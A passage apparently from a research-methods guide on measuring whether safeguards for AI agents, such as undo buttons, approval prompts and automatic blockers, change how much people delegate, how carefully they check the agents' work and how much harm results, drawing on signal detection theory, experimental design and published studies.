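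Yan reported two rates for the same reason. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. But approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake. In that group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Those who approved the call may have been glad of it. Seeded errors, such as deleting a contract, are less ambiguous because users don't want them.

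A single percentage of correct decisions would be misleading. If a fifth of the results are faulty, a participant who accepts them all unread is right 80% of the time. Someone who catches 60% of the faulty results and objects to 10% of the correct ones is right only 84% of the time, despite preventing far more harm. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*. If 1% of people have a disease, a doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy is 99% accurate.

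### Separating ability from suspicion

Signal detection theory uses the detection and false-alarm rates to separate two reasons people miss errors. They may be unable to tell faulty work from correct work, or reluctant to object. The theory assumes that each item makes an impression of a certain strength, and that a person says yes when the impression exceeds a threshold (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). In the office, the impression is how wrong a result looks. Faulty results look worse on average, but some look fine and some correct results look odd.

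The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). The position of the threshold is the criterion, *c*:

d′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −[*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Here *z*, which spreadsheets can calculate, converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a participant catches 6 of 10 faulty actions and wrongly stops 1 of 10 correct ones. Since *z*(0.6) is 0.253 and *z*(0.1) is −1.282, d′ is about 1.53. This means the average faulty action looks to her about one and a half standard deviations worse than the average correct one. Her *c* is 0.51, which is positive because she leans towards accepting.

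The table compares her, as participant A, with two others:

| Participant | Faulty actions caught | Correct actions stopped | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

B catches more errors than A because B objects more readily, but B is no better at distinguishing errors from correct work. C catches as many errors as A but also stops so much correct work that an objection from C is only weak evidence of an error.

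If an undo button made people like B behave like A, their detection rate would fall from 90% to 60%. They would be just as able to detect errors but would need stronger evidence before objecting. A clearer display might then help less than a reminder of the consequences of each error. Similarly, Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their threshold, and remedies designed for that would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see faults.

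The false-alarm rate can also show a difference in ability that is hard to see in the detection rate. Robson and colleagues asked 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices whether pairs of difficult prints came from the same finger. The experts recognised 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%. But the novices declared a match for 52% of the pairs that did not match, compared with 12% for the experts. Their pooled answers give a d′ of about 1.9 for the experts and 0.5 for the novices.

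In those tasks everyone looked at every item, whereas an office worker may miss an error because she never opened the attachment. A lower d′ could therefore mean that she opened fewer files or that she read them less carefully. The log can separate the two:

detection rate = share of faulty results opened × share of errors caught among those opened

A detection rate of 60% might come from opening 75% of the faulty results and catching 80% of the errors in them. If people with the undo button open only 50% of the faulty results but still catch 80% of the errors in those, their detection rate falls to 40% because they check less often, even though they check just as carefully.

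The formula for d′ also assumes that impressions of faulty work vary as much as impressions of correct work. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* tests this assumption on 11 datasets from visual detection tasks. On average, d′ from yes-or-no answers was 29% to 36% higher than measures that drop the assumption, and the excess was larger for people who were more reluctant to say yes. If an undo button makes people more reluctant to object, d′ could make them look better at spotting errors than they are. Experimenters can test the assumption by asking for ratings from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong", but asking after every task would itself encourage people to check the agent's work.

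### Why individual scores are unstable

Participant A's d′ of 1.53 comes from 20 actions, so her true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9.

The office session has even fewer errors. If a participant delegates all 20 tasks, 4 results are faulty and 16 are correct. Someone who catches all four errors has a detection rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of faulty results, and adjusts the false-alarm rate in the same way. With this correction, a participant who objects to two correct results has a d′ of 1.05 if she catches two errors, 1.57 if she catches three and 2.33 if she catches all four. Someone who catches 60% of errors in the long run would, by chance, catch two of the four about 35% of the time, three about 35% of the time and all four about 13% of the time.

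Robson and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, and as many items as practical. Equal numbers would make the agent wrong half the time, which would not suit this experiment, so the experimenter should compare groups rather than individuals. A multilevel model estimates the group's rates while allowing for differences between participants, and *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) recommends this approach over separate scores for each person. The model can also allow for some errors being harder to see than others.

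A short test at the end of the session can measure ability more directly. Each participant judges ten faulty and ten correct results and receives a small payment for every correct judgement. Participants can also give the ratings from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong" during this test, since the ratings can no longer influence the main session. Suppose both groups catch 80% of the errors in the test, but in the session the undo group catches only 40% of similar errors and the control group catches 60%. The two groups are then equally able to find errors, but the undo group made less effort to find them in the session.

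### Confidence, thoroughness and behaviour

It is much easier to ask people how carefully they checked than to measure what they did. *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, compared the two. The researchers gave six short programming tasks to 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python. An AI agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could move on, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions.

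Each participant had two tasks with correct code, two with a silent defect that passed the checks, and two with a visible defect that failed them. A comment beside the failed check explained the problem. The researchers varied the order of the three kinds of task and showed participants the results of their first three solutions before they began the last three.

One silent defect caused a program that adds up customers' bills to ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

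Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable data (39%). The researchers traced how far each case got:

| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 (plus 2 who got there another way) |

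Most participants checked the agent's work, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not understand what it meant. An experimenter who recorded only whether people ran a test would have concluded that nearly all of them were careful.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, but their average confidence barely changed (4.17 and 4.09). Beginners fixed far fewer defects than advanced programmers (17% against 57%), but they were not correspondingly less confident.

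Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. They gave themselves an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Participants who rated themselves more thorough than usual had generally spent longer and run more tests, but those who gave higher ratings overall were not reliably more thorough than others. This limits the ratings' use in comparing safeguards, because the undo group and the control group contain different people. Asking for a rating after every task may also remind participants to check, so the office experiment should save the question for the end.

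Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of this difference is time spent fixing the defect, since the clock covered the whole task. Times are also hard to compare across tasks. Participants fixed the billing defect most often, although that task had the shortest average time, at 6.1 minutes. They fixed the defect in the class-time merging task least often, and that task took an average of 8.7 minutes. The experimenter should therefore compare review times for the same task under different safeguards.

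Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Their gaze settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect than when they missed one (147 against 167). But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rate was higher for the defect they fixed. The heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. The glasses and watch therefore seem an unnecessary expense for an office experiment, although averaging measurements over a whole task might hide brief lapses of attention.

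A visible failure may briefly make people more watchful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

The exercises were short, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because they felt low-stakes. Deductions for uncaught errors might make confidence and behaviour match more closely. But people in other settings also misjudge their control over agents. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission systems, although those who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

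### What approval rates can show

Approval prompts produce simple data because the user either approves or refuses. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and wrote that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex.

A careful person would also approve most prompts if most were harmless. Suppose 2% are dangerous. Someone who refuses every dangerous prompt and 5% of the harmless ones approves 93% of the total (0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93). Someone who refuses 7% at random, without reading any, also approves 93% but catches only 7% of the dangerous prompts.

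A low approval rate is just as hard to interpret. In Yu and colleagues' study, code reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' work in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones. The agents may have earned more trust, a growing workload may have pushed reviewers towards approval, or reviewers may have stopped looking closely. The researchers favour the last explanation because reviewers left fewer comments as approvals rose. However, they did not measure whether the code improved, and better code would also attract fewer comments.

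To find out whether people are paying attention, the experimenter has to know which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research company recruited for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the experiment recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

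The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automatic classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, and 110 got past both. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the combined rate would therefore have been 89.6%, barely higher than the classifier's alone.

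Both percentages are detection rates, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as the 97% approval rate might suggest, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, it would be zero, because they would be refusing harmless and dangerous prompts equally often. The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate for the classifier, since the earlier figure of 0.4% came from the work of Anthropic's own employees.

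The experiment is still much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because each tester was shown one dangerous command and 86% approved it. One command is far too few to judge any individual, but with 1,053 testers the margin of error for the group is only about two percentage points. The figure may not apply to ordinary users, because the testers had no code of their own to protect, and people paid to get through a session may approve more readily than people whose files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that came out ahead.

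Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that followed 50 or more other prompts. People may stop reading prompts after a while, though testers who saw many prompts may also have differed from the rest. The office tasks already come in random order, so the software only has to record how many prompts came before the faulty email. It should also count refusals of correct emails, so the experimenter can tell whether participants who refuse the faulty one have read it.

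## Comparing different people or the same people twice

In a between-subject design, the experimenter gives an undo button to half the participants and compares the two groups. In a within-subject design, every participant works with the button for half the session and without it for the other half, and the experimenter compares each person's behaviour in the two halves. The within-subject design needs far fewer people. However, its participants gain or lose a safeguard partway through, which is different from always or never having one.

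### How many people each design needs

Suppose that the outcome is the share of irreversible tasks a participant delegates. Some people are bold and others cautious whatever their safeguards, so a group with a few extra bold people will delegate more by chance. With *n* people in each group, the variance of the estimated effect is:

variance between subjects = 2σ² ÷ *n*

Here σ is the standard deviation of delegation rates among people in the same condition. Comparing each person with herself removes lasting differences in boldness:

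variance within subjects = 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ *n*

In this formula, *n* is the total number of people, all of whom work under both conditions, and ρ is the correlation between their two scores. The correlation is high if people who delegate a lot with undo also delegate a lot without it.

Suppose the button raises delegation by 0.3 standard deviations, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided 5% test. The effect then has to be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance):

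people per group, between subjects = 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

people in total, within subjects = 2 × 2.8² × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.3² ≈ 87

The between-subject design therefore needs about 350 people. The within-subject design needs about 90 if ρ is 0.5, after a small correction for estimating σ from the data. Even if the two scores were unrelated, it would need only about 175 people, because each person supplies two scores. The correlation between the scores reduces that number to about 90.

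A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined 30 outcomes from published studies and found a median of 0.27 on a measure close to ρ, with values from about zero to 0.93. At 0.27, the office experiment would need about 130 people. Testing the same people twice can still make estimates much more precise. In one survey experiment they reanalysed, 453 people gave their views on government spending for "welfare" and later for "assistance to the poor", or in the reverse order. Using both answers instead of only the first reduced the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033, about the same reduction as recruiting four and a half times as many people.

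The saving in participants is smaller if each person's 20 tasks have to be split between the two conditions. Suppose half the variance in delegation rates comes from lasting differences between people, and half from which tasks happened to be on their lists. With ten tasks per condition instead of 20, the variance from tasks doubles, and the number of people needed rises from about 90 to about 175. Giving everyone 20 tasks in each condition avoids this but makes the session twice as long.

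The advantage of testing the same people repeatedly grows with the number of safeguards compared. With four conditions and 175 people in each, a between-subject experiment needs 700 people, whereas the same 90 could in principle try all four. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) points out that this difference matters most when recruiting a person costs much more than running one more condition.

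Within-subject data can also show how an effect varies from person to person. In *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, List (2025) illustrates this with six sports-card dealers from an experiment on discrimination, who each quoted a price to a man and to a woman. The dealers quoted women $10 more on average, but three dealers accounted for the whole gap, and the other three quoted women the same price or less. If each dealer had met only the first customer, the estimated gap would have been $1.67, and the data would not have shown which dealers discriminated. In a delegation experiment, an average increase of one delegated task per person could mean that everyone delegates one more task or that a fifth of people delegate five more.

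### Losing a safeguard and never having had one

Carry-over occurs when an earlier condition influences later behaviour. A participant who spends the first half with an undo button may get used to delegating freely and checking quickly, and keep doing so after the button disappears. Or she may notice its absence and become more cautious than someone who never had it.

Experimenters usually counterbalance the order, which means that a random half of participants have the button first and the others have it second. In the example below, the button truly raises delegation of irreversible tasks from 30% to 40%, but people who lose it keep some of their old habits:

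| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Undo first | 40% (with undo) | 36% (without undo) |
| Undo second | 30% (without undo) | 40% (with undo) |

The first half gives the right answer of 10 percentage points. The second half gives 4 points, because people who have lost the button delegate 36% instead of 30%. The average of the two halves is 7 points, so counterbalancing has not removed the problem. Liu and Zhang derive the general rule:

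bias = (carry-over in the undo-second group − carry-over in the undo-first group) ÷ 2

Here the bias is (0 − 6) ÷ 2 = −3 points. If losing the button instead made people cautious and they delegated only 24%, the average would be 13 points and the bias would be +3 points. The experimenter could therefore underestimate or overestimate risk compensation.

Carry-over does not bias the comparison if it is equal in both groups. If everyone delegated 6 percentage points more in the second half because they had become used to the agent, the rates would rise from 40% and 30% to 46% and 36%, and the difference would still be 10 points. But there is little reason to expect gaining and losing a safeguard to have equal after-effects. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the same imbalance in drug trials. A placebo is unlikely to affect a patient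 who later takes the drug, but some of the drug's effect may remain when a patient switches to the placebo.

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, point out that detecting an after-effect requires people who stay in one condition throughout, and the usual two orders include none. The experimenter can include them by randomly assigning the safeguard again for the second half, so that some participants stay in the same condition. If people who never have undo delegate 30% in the second half and those who have just lost it delegate 36%, losing the button has an after-effect of 6 percentage points. Ho and Min consider repeated randomisation more credible than ordinary counterbalancing, but still advise against using it to estimate an average effect unless practical problems rule out a between-subject design.

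Another remedy is to leave a gap between the two treatments. Drug trials often do this with a "washout" period, based on how quickly the drug leaves the blood. List notes that economic experiments have no equivalent of a drug's half-life, and suggests varying the gap in a pilot to find out how long it needs to be. An office experiment could hold the two halves a week apart, but some participants would not return, and those who did would still remember the button.

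### What an early mistake does to the second half

Participants in a within-subject experiment start the second half having already seen the agent make mistakes. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 12 of 24 silent defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore people's trust.

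These numbers come from only 12 and six people. The difference was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for this (*p* = 0.046), although it remained after an adjustment for how hard each defect was to find. Across all the silent defects, people did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). The experiment therefore gives a reason to control the order of errors, but not a reliable estimate of how long people stay watchful.

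The same planted error can also leave a different impression under each safeguard, which makes the carry-over between halves unequal. If the agent deletes a contract in the half with undo, the participant may restore it with one click and forget about it. If she starts in the half without undo and loses $3, she may check everything for the rest of the session. She will then take that caution into the half with undo, while someone who had undo first has learned that mistakes are easy to repair.

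Asking participants for both sets of choices before the agent starts work would keep the agent's errors from affecting what they delegate. But like the strategy method, it would show them the two conditions side by side, making the purpose of the study much easier to guess.

### Guessing what the experiment is about

A participant who works with an undo button for half an hour and then loses it has a strong clue that the study is about the button. She may act as she thinks the experimenter expects, or try to prove that the button does not make her careless. Greenwald calls this heightened attention to a treatment "sensitization" and gives the example of workers whose room lighting changes from time to time. They can form theories about what the lighting is supposed to do and respond to those theories as well as to the light.

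Even people with no theory may judge a condition differently when they can compare it with another. List describes an experiment, published by Gneezy in 2005, in which people judged a car seller's lie that would cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of those who saw only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair. Of those who saw both versions, 18% said the same of the $250 lie, presumably because it looked minor beside the $1,000 one. Chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of that size, though List treats it as clear evidence that seeing both conditions changes behaviour. Only 50 people saw a single version, so if they were split evenly between the two, the 36% is nine people out of 25.

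Greenwald suggests disguising a change of condition either by making it so gradually that nobody notices or by altering several irrelevant features at the same time. Gradual change is impossible with an undo button, which is either there or not. But the experimenter could disguise adding or removing the button at the midpoint by also switching to a new colour scheme, a different company and a different set of customers, as long as these changes are the same for everyone.

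List most favours what he calls "stealth" designs, in which people do not notice that their conditions differ. The card dealers, for instance, bargained with many customers a day and had no reason to think that two of them were part of an experiment. A safeguard cannot be tested this way because it can influence what people delegate only if they know about it. List advises great care before choosing a within-subject design in such cases.

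### Why a test for carry-over does not settle the matter

Liu and Zhang show that the test for unequal carry-over is a poor safeguard against error in within-subject experiments. The test checks whether the effect differs between the two halves, and the experimenter combines them if it finds no significant difference. In the survey about welfare, the first half alone had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, but the carry-over test had the same chance of detecting an imbalance only if it was at least 0.34 points. An experiment large enough for a reliable carry-over test would therefore usually be large enough to detect the effect from the first half alone.

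Basing the decision on the test also makes the final result look more certain than it is. With the survey's sample size, a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when carry-over was equal. With an imbalance of 0.19 points, the interval contained it only 43.3% of the time, because the test often failed to detect an imbalance large enough to bias the result.

Liu and Zhang instead recommend giving reasons to expect equal carry-over, and then reporting how large an imbalance would overturn the conclusion. If *t* is the combined estimate divided by its standard error, an originally significant result stops being significant when the imbalance reaches:

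critical imbalance = 2 × (1 − 1.96 ÷ |*t*|) × combined estimate

Suppose combining the two halves gives an estimate that undo raises delegation by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so *t* is 4. The critical imbalance is then 10.2 points. A reader who thinks the effects of gaining and losing the button could differ by that much should not treat the result as established.

In eight papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the estimated imbalance averaged 35% of the combined effect. It would have had to average 117% to make the results statistically insignificant. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2026) reports reruns of six classic political science experiments with 13,163 American adults. Effects were consistently smaller when people answered more than once, by roughly 20% according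 to Liu and Zhang.

That is a modest loss if the aim is only to detect an effect. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would appear as 0.24, and the within-subject experiment would need about 140 people instead of 90, still far fewer than 350. The loss matters more here because the experimenter wants to know whether extra risk-taking cancels the protection, which depends on the size of the effect. Most of this evidence also comes from surveys, and reading a second version of a question probably has less lasting effect on people than losing a safeguard they have relied on for half an hour.

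### Both designs in one study of delegation

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used both designs across 13 experiments on how people ask machines to cheat for them. In one, 597 people could earn from 1 to 6 cents for each of ten die rolls, depending on the number reported. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to report the rolls personally or to instruct a machine through one of three interfaces:

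- rules stating what to report for each possible roll;
- a choice among three sets of training examples, which were honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest;
- a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to 75% when they delegated with rules, 50% with training examples and 15% with the dial. Köbis and colleagues think people find it easier to request cheating when they do not have to spell it out. A between-subject design suits this question, because someone who had just written "if the roll is 1, report 6" would find it hard to claim they didn't know what the dial was for.

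Some of the difference may come from the interfaces. A person who chose at random would count as honest one time in three with the training examples, but only one time in seven with the dial. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of the categories, but random choices on the dial would raise those numbers too. A safeguard experiment avoids this problem if participants in every group delegate with the same button.

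A second experiment assigned 801 people in the same way but let those with a machine report the rolls themselves if they preferred. About half delegated, whichever interface they had. The researchers compared honesty among those who delegated and found almost the same percentages as before. These groups were no longer random, because people chose whether to delegate and different interfaces may have attracted different people. The close match with the first experiment suggests that this made little difference. An office experiment that compares how carefully people check the tasks they chose to delegate has the same weakness, and it could matter more there.

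To compare instructions for machines with instructions for humans, Köbis and colleagues switched to a within-subject design. Each of 390 people reported die rolls personally, wrote instructions for a human and wrote instructions for an AI chatbot, in random order. They did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. In a similar experiment on tax, 695 people wanted the chatbot to declare an average of 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%. This difference was small but statistically significant (*p* = 0.001).

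A between-subject design would almost certainly have missed the difference. The published confidence intervals imply that it was only about 0.06 standard deviations, which would take roughly 4,000 people per group to detect. The researchers recruited a large sample partly in case the order mattered, and they found no order effects. But everyone wrote both sets of instructions within minutes of each other, so some people may have kept them alike to be consistent, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

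The tax experiment also shows that excluding people is less of a problem in a within-subject experiment. The researchers removed 257 people who had written unusable instructions, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. Removing a person deletes all of that person's scores, so every condition still has the same people. In a between-subject experiment, the exclusions could have left different kinds of people in each condition.

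### Matching the design to the question

Greenwald argues that the better design is often the one that resembles the situation of interest. He does not treat a between-subject result as automatically correct, because seeing only one condition is also a particular kind of experience. For example, he prefers a within-subject design for studying how a writer's credibility affects persuasion, because people usually read newspaper columns by several writers in one sitting. He prefers a between-subject design for comparing phobia therapies, since patients do not normally receive several of them. He makes an exception for experiments that test theory, where a clean test may matter more than realism.

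Ho and Min cite a 2012 article by Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn for the argument that many theories in economics and psychology describe how an individual responds when conditions change, and only a within-subject design lets the researcher observe that response in one person. List recommends the same article for its discussion of how people judge an option differently when they can compare it with another.

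For safeguards, the choice depends on whose behaviour the experimenter wants to predict. Someone who installs an agent with an undo button will normally have the button from the first day, so the experimenter needs to compare different people, some with the button and some who never had it. But some users switch from one safeguard to another. For example, some had worked with Claude Code's approval prompts for months before automatic checks became the default. To predict how they would react, an experimenter could give everyone prompts in the first half of the experiment, then move a random half of the participants to the automatic blocker. The habits they bring from the first half are part of what this design is meant to measure.

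### A mixed design

The office experiment can keep most of the advantages of both designs by varying the safeguard between participants and everything else within each participant. Each person has the same safeguard throughout, but makes choices about reversible and irreversible tasks, with small and large losses, and receives both correct and faulty work. This way, no participant sees the button disappear, which would draw attention to it.

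This design is good at showing whether a safeguard affects some tasks more than others. Suppose that undo raises delegation of reversible tasks from 60% to 80% and of irreversible tasks from 30% to 40%. The difference between these two effects is 10 percentage points (20 − 10). Each person's general boldness affects both kinds of task and so largely cancels out:

variance of the difference between effects = 4σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ *n*

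Here *n* is again the number of people per group, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two delegation rates. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 2σ² ÷ *n*, so the experimenter can estimate the difference between the two effects as precisely as either effect alone.

The safeguard's overall effect still needs about 350 people. To reduce that number, the experimenter can ask everyone to choose from a short list of tasks before the instructions mention any safeguard. Half the participants then learn about undo, and everyone chooses from the main list. Adjusting for the earlier choices reduces the variance:

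variance with a baseline = 2σ²(1 − ρ²) ÷ *n*

The experiment needs about 260 people if the correlation between the two lists is 0.5, and about 180 if it is 0.7. Liu and Zhang note that designs in which everyone starts in the same condition avoid unequal carry-over between orders, and 14 of the 33 papers they reviewed used such a design. People may still repeat their earlier choices to be consistent, which would make the button look less influential. The agent should not do any baseline tasks until participants have chosen from the main list, so that its mistakes cannot affect those choices.

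### Counterbalancing and the first half as a fallback

If recruiting is so difficult that each person has to try several safeguards, the order needs careful planning. Four safeguards can appear in 24 different orders, but four orders are enough to put each safeguard once in every position. List gives a suitable arrangement, known as a Latin square, which looks like this when applied to the office experiment:

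| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Undo | Approval prompt | No safeguard | Automatic blocker |
| B | Automatic blocker | No safeguard | Approval prompt | Undo |
| C | Approval prompt | Automatic blocker | Undo | No safeguard |
| D | No safeguard | Undo | Automatic blocker | Approval prompt |

Each safeguard also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, so the experimenter can estimate how behaviour under the approval prompt, for example, depends on which safeguard came before it. The task lists have to rotate separately, because otherwise a difficult list might always appear in the same position.

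Testing each safeguard equally often in each position cancels the effects of practice only if practice affects behaviour equally under every safeguard. A beginner may need the approval prompt to notice that an email is about to go out, whereas someone on her fourth list may already know when to look. If the experimenter wants to know how a safeguard's effect changes with experience, Greenwald recommends following people over time while each stays in a single condition, as in the mixed design.

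The first period of a counterbalanced experiment is an ordinary between-subject experiment, because participants have met only one condition and received it at random. Ho and Min, and Liu and Zhang, all make this point. If carry-over spoils the later periods, the experimenter can fall back on the first period alone, though this fallback is weak in a small experiment. If 90 people take part in an experiment comparing an undo condition with a no-safeguard condition, only 45 have each condition first, and an analysis of the first period has about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

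An experimenter who can recruit 350 people should therefore make the first half the main analysis, and say so before collecting data. The second half adds little to the cost of the experiment and can show what happens when people gain or lose the undo button. Participants should not learn beforehand that the safeguard will change, because someone who expects to lose the button might delegate more while she still has it.

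## Calculating the effect on delegation and on harm

The software has recorded which tasks each participant delegated, which planted errors occurred and which of those errors the participant stopped. The experimenter can use this record to estimate how a safeguard changed people's choices and how much harm followed.

### The harm formula

For each type of task, expected harm is the product of four numbers. The total is the sum over all types:

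expected harm = sum of *N* × *e* × (1 − *s*) × *L*

Here *N* is the number of tasks that the average participant delegates, *e* the agent's error rate, *s* the share of errors stopped and *L* the loss per error. An error counts as stopped if someone catches it before it takes effect or fully reverses it afterwards. Noticing a wrong email after the agent has sent it doesn't count.

Suppose there are ten reversible tasks, with a loss of 1 per error, and ten irreversible tasks, with a loss of 10. The agent errs on 10% of both kinds, and the safeguard is an approval prompt:

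| | Reversible tasks delegated | Irreversible tasks delegated | Errors stopped | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8 | 3 | 50% | 1.90 |
| Prompt, same behaviour | 8 | 3 | 80% | 0.76 |
| Prompt, more delegation | 9 | 6 | 80% | 1.38 |
| Prompt, more delegation and less checking | 9 | 6 | 70% | 2.07 |

In the first row, the reversible tasks contribute 0.40 (8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1) and the irreversible tasks 1.50 (3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 10). If behaviour stayed the same, the prompt would prevent harm of 1.14. Extra delegation adds back 0.62, which cancels 54% of the protection. If people also check less, harm is higher than it was without the prompt. In general:

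share cancelled = (actual harm with safeguard − harm with safeguard and same behaviour) ÷ (harm without safeguard − harm with safeguard and same behaviour)

In the last row the share is 115%. The extra harm there is 1.31, and from the table, 0.62 of it seems to come from delegation and 0.69 from reduced checking. But if the experimenter changes the checking first, reduced checking adds only 0.38 and delegation adds 0.93, because less checking does more damage when people delegate more. The experimenter should report the results for both orders.

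An undo button prevents much less harm, so a smaller increase in delegation can cancel out its benefit. If the button raises the share of errors stopped to 80% for reversible tasks and leaves it at 50% for irreversible ones, it prevents harm of 0.24. Each extra irreversible task delegated adds 0.50, so the button increases harm overall if the average participant delegates half an irreversible task more.

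The share of errors stopped should be calculated from all the errors in a group, not by averaging each participant's share. Suppose half the participants delegate ten irreversible tasks each and stop 60% of the errors, while the other half delegate two each and stop all of them. The average of the participants' shares is 80%, which gives an expected harm of 1.2. The true expected harm is 2.0, because the participants who delegate more stop a smaller share of the errors.

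Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) made a similar calculation for face masks in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*. Experimenters, masked or unmasked, asked pedestrians in Paris for directions. Across more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians stood 1 to 4 cm closer when the experimenter wore a mask. The researchers then modelled infection risk under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, with the mask only halving the risk and people standing 15 cm closer. Even then, the shorter distance did not cancel all of the mask's protection. The calculation covers only distance, though, and masks might also lead people to meet more often, which would be equivalent to delegating more tasks.

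According to *Give PrEP a chance*, a commentary on HIV prevention, Peltzman claimed complete cancellation in 1975, concluding that American car safety standards had no overall effect, but later research found this to be wrong.

### A regression for the choices

The raw delegation rates don't show how much of a difference could come from the particular people and tasks in the experiment. A logistic regression can take both into account. It predicts the log-odds of delegating, ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability that a participant delegates a task:

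log-odds = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*I* + β₃(*S* × *I*) + person + task

*S* is 1 if the participant has the safeguard and 0 otherwise, and *I* is 1 if the task is irreversible. The last two terms allow some people to be bolder than others and some tasks to be more tempting. Leaving those terms aside, the delegation rates in the example give these values:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds for a reversible task without the safeguard | 1.39 (80%) |
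| β₁ | Effect of the safeguard on reversible tasks | 0.81 (from 80% to 90%) |
| β₂ | Difference between irreversible and reversible tasks without the safeguard | −2.23 (30% instead of 80%) |
| β₃ | Extra effect of the safeguard on irreversible tasks | 0.44 |

β₁ is the safeguard's effect on reversible tasks only, not its overall effect. For irreversible tasks, the effect is β₁ + β₃, or 1.25, which raises the rate from 30% to 60%.

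In *Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation*, DeBruine and Barr (2021) call for both terms whenever people and tasks are samples. In the office, the safeguard may also affect some tasks more than others, and irreversibility may deter some people more than others. The regression should include both kinds of variation, or the results will look too certain.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, used a simpler regression. Its 240 participants made 7,200 choices between answering a question themselves and letting an AI answer. The regression included a fixed adjustment for each of the three kinds of task and accounted for repeated choices by the same person. Fixed adjustments are reasonable for conclusions about those three kinds of task, whereas the 20 office tasks represent office work in general.

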